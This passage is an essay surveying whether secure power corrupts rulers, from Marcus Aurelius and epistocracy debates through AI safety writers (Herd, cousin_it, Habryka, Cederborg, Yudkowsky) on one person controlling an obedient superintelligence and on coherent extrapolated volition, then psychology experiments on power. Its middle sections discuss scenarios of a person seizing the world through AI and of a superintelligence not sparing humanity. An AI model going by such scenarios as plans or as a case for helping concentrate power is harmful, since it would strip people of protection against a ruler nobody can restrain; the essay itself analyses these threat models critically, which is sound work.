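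The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, a Stoic philosopher, is the usual example. An ancient biography reports that he often quoted Plato's sentence about philosophers and kings. Each of the four emperors from Trajan to Marcus had come to power through adoption by a predecessor with no living son. Marcus had a son, Commodus, and made him co-emperor in 177. Marcus died three years later, when Commodus was eighteen. Commodus put many senators to death and fought as a gladiator, and conspirators had him strangled in 192.

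Cassius Dio, a senator who lived through the reign, thought Commodus was simple and cowardly rather than wicked by nature, and that his companions led him into cruelty until it became second nature. This happened even though Marcus had left him some of the best senators as guardians. If Dio is right, Marcus, a philosopher with the resources of an empire, could not pass on his virtue even to a son he raised himself.

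A defender of Marcus can say that he had no safe alternative, because a rival emperor could hardly have let Commodus live, and passing Commodus over might have started a civil war. That is a fair excuse, but it also means that a wise ruler's good intentions were not enough to secure a good successor. Adoption had worked for most of a century partly because the earlier emperors had no surviving sons.

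### Meritocracy and epistocracy

Recent defenders of rule by the wise propose much less than Plato did. In *The China Model* (2015), Daniel Bell, a political theorist who has taught for many years in China, defends what he calls political meritocracy. He would keep democratic elections for local government, experiment with policies at the levels above it, and choose national leaders for their ability, social skill and virtue, through examinations and decades of assessment in lower offices. Plato's guardians similarly spend fifteen years in junior posts. Unlike Plato, Bell begins his list of the system's problems with the risk that able leaders will abuse their power. He also lists the risks that the elite may close itself off and that outsiders may not accept its right to rule.

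Bell pointed to collective leadership and term limits as protections against another Mao. In 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency. That change shows how vulnerable such protections are when the people they restrain can repeal them, though it does not refute Bell's ideal, which he distinguished from Chinese practice.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the American philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. He argues that just as defendants have a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence, citizens have a right not to live under the decisions of an incompetent electorate. He therefore favours trying epistocracy, in which political power depends partly on knowledge. For example, a state might give extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political facts, or let a council of knowledgeable citizens veto laws but not make them.

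David Estlund had already answered the underlying argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Being right about medicine does not entitle a doctor to force treatment on a patient. Estlund also warned that any test might favour groups who share an unnoticed bias. Brennan can reply that majorities are not entitled to rule either, at least when they decide incompetently.

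In 2018, Samuel Bagg argued that equal votes and contested elections are valuable mainly because they make it harder for any group to entrench itself in power. This objection to rule by the wise does not depend on ordinary voters being wise. Better-informed voters might choose better policies for a while, but whoever writes the test that people must pass to vote could use it to exclude their opponents.

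Brennan would keep contested elections, constitutional rights and the separation of powers, and Bell wants independent bodies to fight corruption. Both argue about how to choose officials whom others can still restrain. If either is right, knowledge and experience should count for more in politics, but someone could accept both books in full and still refuse to trust the wisest candidate with power that nobody could take back.

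## The case that most people would rule well if their power were secure

Plato wanted to find and train exceptional rulers, while Han Fei thought such people were too rare to wait for. Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, thinks the search may be unnecessary. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that most people would rule well if their power were secure enough that they had no reason to fear losing it. He thinks the saying that power corrupts fits history only because every ruler so far has had something to fear.

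Herd developed this argument in a debate with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. They imagined a superintelligence that obeys one person or a few people. Each man wrote an opening statement, sent it privately to the other, and then revised his own to better withstand the other's arguments. They repeated this for about ten rounds over a month and published when both were ready to stop, although they still disagreed. This gave each of them time to answer the other's best points, but readers of the final statements cannot tell which arguments either man dropped.

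Both debaters would prefer that nobody built such a machine, or that someone built one that followed human morality instead of one person's orders. Herd defends the single ruler only as the least bad choice. He expects the first AGIs to follow instructions, which would put whoever instructs them in charge, and he thinks one person with that power would be less dangerous than many.

### Why security might make people kinder

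Herd asks only that a ruler be "basically good," which he defines as wishing others more good than ill. He thinks the vast majority of people qualify, including most psychopaths. He notes that most people look after their children and pets, and that few give exactly nothing to strangers. But he treats the desire for power or dominance as largely separate, so a basically good person might wish everyone well and still insist on being in charge.

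Herd argues that so many basically good people have ruled badly because of fear, scarcity and ignorance. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured, and a Russian noble who freed his serfs would have become poor. Herd says that everything he knows about serfdom came from asking two AI models, so that example illustrates his view more than it supports it. He thinks a loyal superintelligence would remove all three causes, because its owner would have no rivals to fear, more wealth than he could use, and the truth whenever he asked for it.

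Two conclusions follow, and Herd does not always distinguish them. One is that a secure ruler would behave better with the motives he already has. This would be disclosure with a good result, because power would let him act on a kindness that had been too risky before. The other is that his character would improve, which is the opposite of corruption. Herd thinks circumstances shape character much more than most people suppose, and expects that over decades of safety the ruler would become less defensive, so that when critics called him a tyrant and a buffoon, he would ask his machine whether they had a point.

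Herd sums up this second conclusion as "secure power probably purifies". He means that the ruler's beliefs and values would become more coherent, which helps only if they were good on balance to begin with, since a sadist would become more consistently sadistic.

The first conclusion assumes less about human nature, and Herd relied on it when challenged. When a commenter doubted that an idle ruler would grow morally, he replied that he did not expect anyone's values to change, and that the average person's good will would be enough with a superintelligence to act on it. That is hard to reconcile with an essay about how power improves people, but it leaves him with a simpler, more defensible argument.

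Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent if one powerful person controls a superintelligence for as long as he likes. For the people most likely to get control, he puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 per cent. He says that he is very uncertain, has spent limited time on the subject, and that his guesses are no more reliable than the intuitions he criticises. Together, the two ranges account for all the probability, leaving none for futures that are merely poor. Herd thinks a dull future would be unlikely to last because the ruler would eventually want something better. But his list of risks includes a ruler who never accepts that conscious machines matter morally and one who wants adulation, and neither has to be a sadist.

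A comment on *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, an essay about what individuals would want after long reflection, gives similar figures and explains more of the reasoning behind them. The commenter guesses, without measurements, that when they are under no pressure, about 1 per cent of all people and about 10 per cent of those who reach great power have more sadism than empathy. The second figure is higher because psychopaths are more likely to seek power. The commenter also looked for hereditary rulers who had lived fairly free of pressure, and judged that about half had ruled well and that the nobles around them had captured the rest. The comment names none of these rulers, so nobody can check the count. If the count is right, the closest historical cases to secure power produced good rulers about half the time, and the rest of Herd's 90 per cent depends on what a superintelligence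 would add.

### The arithmetic of cheap generosity

A superintelligence might add so much wealth that even a slightly kind ruler could make everyone rich. If the world's output grew to a million times today's and the ruler gave away 1 per cent of it, everyone else would share ten thousand times what the world now produces. Even 0.0001 per cent would leave them with as much as the whole world produces today.

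Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* (2026) repeats the calculation for smaller growth. If the economy grew a hundredfold, about as much as in the Industrial Revolution, the necessary share would be 1 per cent. Americans now redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government. Only the charity figure is relevant to a ruler whom nobody can tax, and Americans give that much when their neighbours may think less of them for giving nothing.

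*By default capital will matter more than ever after agi* describes a less favourable case, in which only the United States gets rich and its government does nothing for anyone else. If American billionaires spent 1 per cent of their wealth on foreigners, their wealth would have to double 16 times (a roughly 70,000-fold increase) before that 1 per cent could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This would take eight years if their wealth doubled every six months.

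These sums depend on enormous growth and, more seriously, on the ruler giving something. If s is zero, the others get nothing however large G becomes. They could also end up much poorer than they are now. People today can sell their work, but a ruler with a superintelligence would not need to buy it, and he might own the land that grows their food.

Yudkowsky argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* that we should not expect an owner to spare anyone a small part of its wealth just because that wealth is vast. No law of economics guaranteed that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. He was writing about machines, though, and Herd can reply that very few people don't care about others at all. That is probably true, but the evidence from charity shows only that most people give to someone, while a single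 ruler would have to provide for all his subjects, including those he despises.

A generous ruler might also prefer other beneficiaries. cousin_it imagines an overlord rich enough to easily spare resources for his favourite creatures, and asks why those would be us. He could make new beings who suited him better, or keep a few people he liked and discard the rest. Herd counts people's affection for their pets in their favour, but this is little comfort, because people bred dogs from wolves to suit themselves and decide which puppies will be born.

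Competition is the third way for the sum to fail. cousin_it argues that if several people controlled rival superintelligences, each would have to devote whatever resources it took to keep up, and those who cared least about ordinary people would have an advantage. Herd expects the struggle to be brief. He says that even 1 per cent of such a fast-growing economy would make people richer than they have ever been, but a ruler who believes that 1 per cent could decide the war will not give it away.

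Herd's main case escapes this objection because his ruler has no rivals left. But the ruler first had to win power, and Herd himself believes that competition for power makes people worse. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* adds that people willing to seize power are more likely than others to have dark triad traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness). Herd replies that the good effects of security would usually outweigh this damage eventually. Nobody has ever been secure enough to test that. The winner would also have to believe that he was safe, and a man who had just defeated several conspiracies might keep looking for more, or start to wonder whether he could trust the machine.

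### What cousin_it expects from an overlord

cousin_it thinks the size of the gap in power matters more than the ruler's circumstances. In general, he says, subjects have fared worse the more absolute and less accountable their ruler's power was. His best comparison holds the ruler constant. Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese in the same years, so a difference in his character cannot explain the difference in treatment.

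Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with a superintelligence would have no such need. cousin_it offers the example of the early United States, which did not need Native Americans' labour, but the settlers wanted their land. The stronger side had something to gain in both cases, so neither can show how people behave when they have great power and nothing to gain by abusing it. Both do show that people with ordinary motives will do terrible things to those who cannot resist.

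One reader of Herd's essay thought this last point refuted him. Herd had found that powerful people hurt others for profit or sex and not out of pure cruelty, and the reader accused him of wishful thinking for treating this as good news. Nearly everyone feels such temptations, the reader said, and a good person resists them. Herd replied that someone can have weak principles without being a sadist, and that profit would no longer tempt a ruler whose machine could outproduce everybody else.

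Herd's answer works for rubber and land, which a superintelligence could supply or replace, but less well for sex, obedience and admiration if the ruler wants them from particular people who would rather refuse. Herd told another commenter that a man who was not very sadistic would want partners who liked and respected him. Many would, but the reader's complaint was about men who prefer a willing partner and, when they cannot have one, force someone unwilling.

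cousin_it also doubts that the ruler would accept a machine that told him the truth. Rulers have always wanted advisers who agree with them, he says, and he mentions the American government's demand that Anthropic, an AI company, let officials use its models without restriction. That example is weak, since a customer can object to restrictions without wanting flattery. But Herd concedes much of the general point in a footnote, where he says that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that the same tendency will lead rulers to tell their machines to flatter them.

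cousin_it still worries that a ruler who is honest with himself and means well could impose his religion or ideology on everyone. Such a ruler might put gay people through conversion therapy, or try to create a New Soviet Man, the selfless citizen communists hoped to produce. Creighton's persecutors also meant well, but unlike this ruler, they faced people who could resist them.

Herd thinks basically good people would allow free speech, because controlling what others think seems obviously evil. Yet he counts a future locked into traditional values as fairly good, as long as everyone in it is happy. He judges a future partly by whether the people in it approve of it, and a ruler with a superintelligence could change what they approve of. If conversion therapy worked, for example, the people who had been through it might be grateful. Herd also asks whether thoughtful people alive today would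 approve, which is a better safeguard, but the ruler would not have to consult them.

### Comfort and status

The commenter who doubted that an idle ruler would grow argued that comfort breeds complacency, and that people improve morally through hard work and unpleasant feelings, which usually come from necessity or bad luck. A ruler who never had to face them would need a strong wish to leave his comfort, and a superintelligence could always offer him something more fun. The commenter imagined giving the same power to a three-year-old whose mind would mature only if the child asked, and thought it was hard to say what that child, or an adult, would become.

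Herd's hope that a ruler will eventually choose something better depends on time. Suppose that on any given day there is one chance in 10,000 that he asks his machine to help him become wiser. Over a century, the chance that he asks at least once is about 97 per cent. The commenter objected that he might first make some other request that changed him so much that he would never ask for wisdom. If the daily chance of that is three in 10,000, the chance that wisdom comes first is only 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent, and more time does not raise it. Both daily chances are invented, but the example shows that more time helps only if the ruler's other choices leave him able to change his mind.

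Another commenter pointed out that many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. A dictator would probably worry too, and would want to shape the culture so that people thought well of him. Herd agreed that this was a real concern, but thought it a far milder pressure than the fear that someone will torture your family to death. He also thought it might help, because the easiest way to be widely loved would be to give people what they want. In his essay, he is willing to accept a weekly holiday in the ruler's honour, and he thinks most people would rather be remembered as heroes than as villains if both were equally easy.

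The desire for admiration, which Byrnes calls Approval Reward, could make a ruler generous, but it also gives him a reason to silence anyone who refuses to admire him. Herd admits that the ruler could have his machine make everyone think highly of him, but doubts that admiration obtained this way would satisfy anybody. That may be true, but rulers have often settled for applause they had ordered. More wealth would not satisfy the desire either, since status is relative. Astral Codex Ten allows that even if everyone becomes richer than they are today, some people might still be bothered that a neighbour has a moon 20 per cent bigger than theirs. Even a ruler who owned more than everyone else could resent someone whom people liked better.

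## The case for trusting people as they would be after long reflection

Herd's secure ruler might never ask his machine to make him wiser, but another argument starts from what he would want if he did. On this view, people as they are may be unfit for superhuman power, but most would want good things once they had learned the facts, thought for as long as they needed and outgrown the motives they dislike in themselves.

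### From ideal observers to extrapolated people

Philosophers used idealised people to define right and wrong long before anyone proposed using them to instruct a machine. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how everyone is affected, has no personal stake or passions, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. Critics objected that two observers could meet all these conditions and still disagree.

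Firth's theory is little help in judging a tyrant, because making him disinterested and dispassionate removes the ambition and hatred that made him dangerous. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) started with an actual person and let that person's own wishes determine what should change about them. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. A friend who knew this would not help Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew better. He wanted a superintelligence to act on people's volitions.

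To work out Fred's volition, the machine predicts what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people, when his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, the murder is not part of his volition. The machine must also model Fred growing up further in the company of other people, since Yudkowsky did not want to know what someone would become by making all his decisions alone in a padded cell. It should count only the desires that Fred would want it to count.

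That last rule protects Steve only because Fred disapproves of his own hatred. A man who was proud of his hatred might want the machine to keep it.

Extrapolating humanity is safer in this respect. Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, the machine works out what everyone would want after long reflection and acts only where those wishes strongly agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* notes that nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings. The machine should therefore prevent the first and leave the second alone. Yudkowsky also suggested that a strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent, and that preventing something should take less agreement than making it happen.

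A cruel wish would therefore have to overcome the objections of everyone it threatened. If a machine extrapolated only one person's wishes, nobody else's objection would count unless that person cared about it.

### Vladimir Putin after reflection

Habryka (2026) takes up this harder case in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*. On LessWrong, the discussion site he runs, people often use "CEV" for one person's extrapolated volition as well as humanity's. He asks what Putin would do with the world if he had everything he wanted, had no need to defend his rule, and could make himself wiser and learn any fact. Habryka expects the result to be pretty good, though less good by Habryka's own standards than the result of extrapolating himself.

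He claims that what Putin would want after long reflection would be better than an empty universe, and better than what a random mammal or a present-day language model would want if it developed without human supervision. He does not claim that all minds come to want the same things as they grow wiser. He thinks most animals would end up with values very distant from ours, and that people may also end up far from one another.

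Like Herd, Habryka thinks tyrants do much of their harm to stay in power. He draws on *The Dictator's Handbook*, by two political scientists, which explains why a ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy off cronies and crush rivals, whatever he prefers. He also thinks the climb to the top selects mainly for competence. He guesses that Putin is more evil than about 90 per cent of people, which is bad but far from unique, and that people exaggerate how evil their enemies' leaders are. Putin has friends and presumably people he loves, and Habryka expects him to share most people's sense of beauty.

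Someone who wished others well in general could still cause enormous suffering as a by-product, as people do when they farm animals for meat. Habryka answers that the best way to produce beef is to grow muscle and fat without a cow's mind, and he expects a superintelligence to leave out the mind in anything it makes for a narrow purpose. The scale of revenge is also limited, because a ruler who hated Bob could torture him and thousands of other enemies forever, but would have little reason to make trillions of copies of Bob to torture. Habryka is more than 90 per cent confident that Putin's case would turn out well, and he puts the chance that Putin actively enjoys the full depth of other people's suffering at about 3 per cent.

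These numbers are guesses, and Habryka says he wrote the essay quickly. Reflection does add to Herd's argument that security removes a ruler's reasons to fear people, because knowledge would also remove hatreds that depend on false beliefs. Hatreds and pleasures that depend on neither fear nor false beliefs would remain.

### Cruelty that survives reflection

Thane Ruthenis, who commented on the essay, thinks there are many of these. He wrote that some people enjoy terrorising others and get something from it that admiration cannot give them, and that many also like having a group they are allowed to be cruel to. He said he would expect a worse result from Putin controlling an AGI than from human extinction.

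His best example is a religious zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. If the zealot wants this only because he believes God commands it, he will stop wanting it when he learns that there is no God. But if he has come to see hell as part of what makes a world just, he may still want it after he stops believing. Habryka replied that hardly anyone with an intact mind would choose to keep false beliefs about things that matter. That is a good answer in the first case, but in the second the zealot's wish no longer depends on the false belief, and he would see a world without hell as unjust.

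Another commenter imagined a man who hates Bob so much that no amount of torture satisfies him, so he keeps making more copies of Bob to hurt. Habryka thought this looked more like a dysfunctional loop than something a person would endorse on reflection. The commenter answered that some people would be happy to lose such a hatred, but that others' hatred might lead them to preserve it. Such a man would realise that Bob would suffer less if he let go of his hatred, and would therefore arrange his reflection so that it could never change his mind about Bob. The outcome depends on how the man feels about his hatred, just as Steve's safety depended on how Fred felt about his.

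Another objection is that Habryka applies his beef argument only to bad outcomes. He expects a tyrant who wants admirers or victims to end up with things too simple to suffer, because the tyrant does not care about their inner lives. One reader asked why the same man would fill the universe with happy people who have inner lives. Habryka could answer that people love their children as whole persons but usually want admirers for a narrower purpose. This answer helps with vain rulers but not with a man who wants his victims to be real. Habryka concedes that such men exist, though he thinks they are very rare.

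A ruler could waste the future without being especially cruel. Ruthenis describes one who hoards the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keeps only a small court that lives and dies at his whim. If he torments a thousand enemies, they are one person in a billion in a universe of a trillion contented people, but one in ten in a court of ten thousand. Habryka thinks a court would not stay small, because nearly everyone wants children and grandchildren. But the ruler might not want rivals for his resources, and many kings have killed their own relatives for that reason.

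How much a few victims would worsen the future is partly an ethical question. One commenter would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person was tortured for as long as physically possible. Habryka asked another commenter to imagine a wonderful life interrupted by a tenth of a second of torture every ten thousand years, which most people would accept. That commenter replied that the comparison works only if endless torture is just many brief moments added together, and if one person's happiness can make up for another's agony as happiness can make up for agony within a single life. People who differ on this could agree on every fact about Putin's character and still disagree about whether a future under him would be better than no future.

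### Different routes to different people

A reply posted on 6 May 2026, *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, questions whether a person has only one extrapolated volition. Its example is Hitler gaining perfect knowledge and perfect control over his own mind. If he gains the knowledge first, he learns that the Jews did not cause the things he blamed on them, and he gives up his antisemitism in embarrassment. If he gains the control first, he notices that learning might change his values and fixes them in place before learning anything else.

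The obvious remedy is to give Hitler the knowledge first. But someone who reasons badly can explain away any fact, so he would need to become more rational before the knowledge could help, which already means changing how his mind works. One commenter denied that giving someone knowledge can be separated from changing his mind, since learning that your wife has been unfaithful changes you as surely as surgery would. On this view, a Hitler who has locked his beliefs in place has not completed the extrapolation, so his case is no evidence of where it leads. This defends the definition of extrapolated volition, but a real ruler could still lock his beliefs.

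The essay gives a rough guess that between 5 and 50 per cent of people would go on hurting others for non-strategic reasons even with godlike knowledge and security. A commenter thought the estimate mixed people who would take revenge on particular enemies with people who would want suffering on a vast scale, and put the second group below 5 per cent. Nobody has data on this. The essay also describes well-meaning people who would still cause a catastrophe, such as someone who believes that death gives life meaning and therefore makes everyone mortal forever.

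Gradual change has its own danger, because each step can look reasonable to the person taking it. Suppose a ruler makes many improvements to his mind, each of which removes a thousandth of his remaining concern for other people. After a thousand changes he has about 37 per cent of his original concern left (0.999^1000), and after five thousand he has less than 1 per cent. Commenters suggested keeping a copy of his original self to approve every large change. The copy could catch this drift, but it might also veto real moral progress, as a Roman slaveholder's copy might veto the end of slavery.

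The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that different ways of idealising the same person give different answers, and that the person's present attitudes may not settle which way to use. One commenter gave the example of a man who dislikes beer. He could train himself to enjoy it or continue to avoid it, and on reflection he would be content either way. The difference hardly matters for beer, but a person could also be content on reflection with or without a taste for mercy.

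Yudkowsky anticipated that extrapolating a person's wishes could lead to many different places. He called this "spread" and said that a machine should be cautious about acting on wishes with a lot of it. He also wanted to measure "distance", or how hard it would be to explain someone's extrapolated volition to their present self. These precautions are sensible, but they limit what extrapolation could achieve. If reflection could make a tyrant either much better or much worse, a cautious machine would do little on his behalf.

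Carlsmith has also asked whether people's values are close enough for one person's ideal world to be good for anyone else. Many AI safety researchers fear that a machine with values slightly different from ours would create a terrible world by pushing those values to an extreme. Carlsmith points out that small differences between people's values might also grow when pushed to an extreme.

The loss would depend on how people's values differ. Suppose Ruth cares about music and gardens in the ratio 51 to 49, her brother cares about them in the ratio 49 to 51, and neither ever tires of getting more of either. If Ruth were given the universe, she would fill it with music. Her brother would get 49 points out of a possible 51, or about 96 per cent of what he could have had. But if he thinks a world without gardens is worthless, he gets nothing, even though the two might have given to the same charities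 all their lives. If Ruth does tire of music, she will plant some gardens too, which reduces the danger.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubts that human judgment would work properly under such conditions. He compares people to machine-learning systems, which can perform well in situations like those in their training but fail badly in unfamiliar ones. People's moral feelings developed among neighbours with similar bodies, short lives and few options, and nobody knows how those feelings would respond to a choice between new kinds of minds to create. A person who had thought for ten thousand years would also be in a situation no human has faced, so long reflection could produce the failures it was supposed to correct.

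### When the cruel can bargain

Extrapolating everyone's wishes spreads the risk, but only if the machine combines them safely. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) examines a version in which each person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament. The delegates bargain as if one randomly chosen vote would decide the outcome, although the machine will actually count the votes. This pretence gives minorities some influence. Without it, any narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. Cederborg assumes that each delegate represents its person perfectly, so the problem he finds would remain even if extrapolation worked.

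In a hypothetical parliament of three, Anna and Ben want everyone to live well, while Carl sincerely believes that the other two are heretics who deserve the worst punishment possible.

| Outcome | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives well | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Milder punishment | −30 | −30 | 40 |
| Worst punishment | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| No deal (the imagined lottery) | −32.7 | −32.7 | 33.3 |

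Without a deal, Anna has a two-in-three chance of getting 1 and a one-in-three chance of getting −100, an average of about −32.7. Carl offers to vote for the milder punishment if both others do. All three prefer his offer to the lottery, so they vote for it unanimously and the machine punishes Anna and Ben. In an ordinary vote, Anna and Ben would have beaten Carl two to one.

Carl has this influence because he is cruel. If he were merely selfish and wanted to leave Anna and Ben with nothing, Anna's worst outcome would be 0 and her average without a deal would be 2/3, so she would refuse any offer worth less than 2/3. If Carl could threaten −1,000 instead of −100, she would accept anything better than about −333.

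In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection. He supposed that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else, slightly worse than nothing. So they would give up the entire future in return for not going to hell. He concluded that nobody should start the bargaining from such a lottery.

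Cederborg proposes ignoring any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. Carl wants Anna and Ben to suffer, so his wish to punish them would be ignored, and he would have nothing to threaten them with. The rule would need careful wording to exclude an inquisitor who believed that burning heretics saved their souls, since he would call his wish concern for their well-being. Cederborg thinks common-sense definitions would be enough. A machine with accurate information about whether burning saves souls could at least reject the inquisitor's claim on the facts.

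### Trusting the result without trusting the ruler

If Habryka is right that Putin's wishes after long reflection would be good for everyone, that would be a reason to trust a machine that worked out those wishes and acted on them. But it would not support letting Putin rule while he thought things over, because a ruler can stop reflecting whenever he dislikes the conclusions he is approaching.

Putin might also never begin to reflect. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, thought that even with an obedient superintelligence, Putin would probably not change his mind about anything crucial, because people dislike hearing that they are wrong. Habryka answered that Putin understands the value of intelligence and might have centuries or millennia to seek more of it. But a person can become much more intelligent without questioning what he wants. One reader pointed out that Putin might even lock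 in his present values, since by those values it would be rational to do so. Habryka agreed that his argument covers only a ruler with a capable and well-aligned machine, and that most ways for Putin to gain such power would turn out much dumber.

Yudkowsky made a similar distinction between machines and people. In ordinary life, he wrote, nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests, because people predict one another too poorly and are too fond of interfering. A ruler who says his subjects would thank him after enough reflection is making the same claim.

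Handing the decision to a procedure also gives power to whoever designs it. No one has defined extrapolated volition precisely enough to build it, and a critic of Habryka's essay argued that the outcome would depend more on the missing mathematics than on Putin's psychology. If the result surprised the designers, they could not easily tell whether it was wise or mistaken. If they felt free to reject any answer they disliked, the future would depend on their dispositions instead. Yudkowsky wanted an early version of the machine to stop when people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. It might shut itself down or call a programmer, who would have to decide what to do without having done any of the reflection.

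## Does holding power make people worse? Experiments

Putin and most of the other rulers discussed in this debate wanted power before they had it, so their conduct alone cannot show what power did to them. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning power at random. It is harder for them to tell whether power corrupted participants or revealed dispositions they already had, because most participants hold power for less than an hour.

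### Kipnis's managers

In 1972, a year after the Stanford Prison Experiment, the American psychologist David Kipnis published *Does Power Corrupt?* He had asked 28 business students to supervise workers on a simulated job. Half could raise or cut the workers' pay and transfer them, while the other half could only talk to them. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance so that every student supervised an equally good team.

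MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, reports that the managers with these powers tried to influence a worker 198 times and relied on persuasion in only 32 attempts, or 16 per cent. The other managers used persuasion every time, but they had nothing else to use, so the managers' opinions of their workers are more revealing. Those with power thought their workers less able and less valuable, although the work was the same. They tended to attribute the workers' efforts to something external, such as pay, whereas managers without power were almost three times as likely to credit the workers' own motivation. Only 5 of the 14 managers with power (35 per cent) wanted to meet their worker for a coffee or a coke, against 11 of the 14 without it (79 per cent).

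These results suggest how power could corrupt someone who does not want to exploit anyone. A manager who gets work done by threatening to cut pay cannot tell whether the worker would have done it anyway. He credits the threat, thinks less of the worker, and sees less reason to ask politely next time. A ruler who could compel everyone would have even less chance to learn what people would do for him willingly.

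MacLellan looked for a replication of Kipnis's 1972 experiment and asked specialists in the field, but none of them knew of one. In his own pilot study, managers hardly ever used their powers, and having those powers made no obvious difference to how they rated their workers. He suggested that open displays of power had become less acceptable at work since 1972. The pilot covered only 28 attempts at leadership, too few to overturn Kipnis's result, which itself rested on a sample hardly large enough to establish it.

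### Cookies, foreheads and failed replications

In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the approach-inhibition theory to explain how power affects people. Powerful people can get more of what they want and have less to fear from others. According to the theory, this strengthens the mental system that pursues rewards, so they feel good, decide quickly and act on impulse. People without power depend on others who might punish them, which strengthens the system that watches for threats, so they worry more, study other people closely and hold back. On this account, power only loosens the restraint on motives a person already has, so it should make people as ready to act on generous impulses as on greedy ones.

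In the best-known illustration of the theory, experimenters put students in groups of three and picked one at random to judge the other two. When a plate of cookies arrived, the judge was more likely than the others to take an extra one, chew with an open mouth and leave crumbs. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a survey of this research, lists many similar findings, in which powerful people interrupt more, stereotype more and pay less attention to suffering. It also warns that most of the experiments used small groups of students and slight differences in power.

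In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested whether power affects people's attention to others. They asked some participants to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Each participant then drew a capital E on their own forehead. About 33 per cent of those who had recalled having power drew the E so that it read correctly from their own point of view but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. Galinsky concluded that power makes people less likely to consider how things look to somebody else.

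Writing about power is a weak substitute for having it. Sturm and Antonakis (2014) criticised such methods in their review of the field, *Interpersonal Power*, because participants may guess what the researcher expects and act accordingly. Someone who has just written about being in charge can easily guess that the next task is about power. In 2016, a large collaboration called Many Labs 3 repeated one of the perspective-taking experiments from Galinsky's paper with students at about twenty universities and found that recalling power made practically no difference.

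Power posing held up worse in replication. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap tested 42 people and reported that a few minutes in an expansive posture raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people more willing to gamble. Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested 200 people in 2015 and found that those in the expansive posture reported feeling more powerful, but neither their hormones nor their gambling changed. Carney later said she no longer believed in the effect.

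Later studies have also cast doubt on some findings about social class. Paul Piff and colleagues had reported that richer people gave less to others and behaved less ethically. In 2020 Angelos Stamos and colleagues repeated the giving experiment in two preregistered studies and did not find the difference. In a study published in 2021, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop delivered envelopes of money to the wrong Dutch households as if by mistake. Rich households were more likely than poor ones to pass them on. Wealth is different from power over people, but writers often cite the original findings as evidence that privilege corrupts.

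Fraud is another reason for caution. In 2010 Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Galinsky reported that powerful people condemned cheating more than others did, but also cheated more. Stapel turned out to have invented data in many papers. Lammers says that an investigating committee cleared his work on power, and that he and other co-authors collected the data themselves. Even if he is right, the finding needs support from independent researchers.

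These failures weaken the evidence that a brief feeling of power changes how people treat others, but not the evidence from experiments in which one person can actually take another's money.

### Leaders with real money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind at a Swiss business school (*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, 2015). They divided power into two parts, the number of people a leader can affect (followers) and the number of choices the leader has (discretion), and varied each separately.

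In the first experiment, the researchers divided 478 students into 162 leaders and their anonymous followers, who were in the same room. Each leader made one decision. If he left the payments unchanged, he received 220 points and each follower received 190. He could give up 10 points to make the payments more equal, which raised the group's total. He could also take an extra 50 points, which cost his followers 60, and some leaders could take 150, which cost their followers 180. The 150-point option was worth about eight dollars to the leader. Taking points always reduced the group's total, because followers lost six points for every five the leader gained. The researchers called both ways of taking antisocial, though they did not use that word with the students.

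*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) analyses the decisions of 149 leaders in a version of the same experiment at another European university. The table gives the proportion of leaders who took extra money at their followers' expense. Bendahan's figures are estimates from a statistical model, while Giurge's come from simple counts.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
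|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 choices | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 choices | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 choices | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 choices | 78% | 47% |

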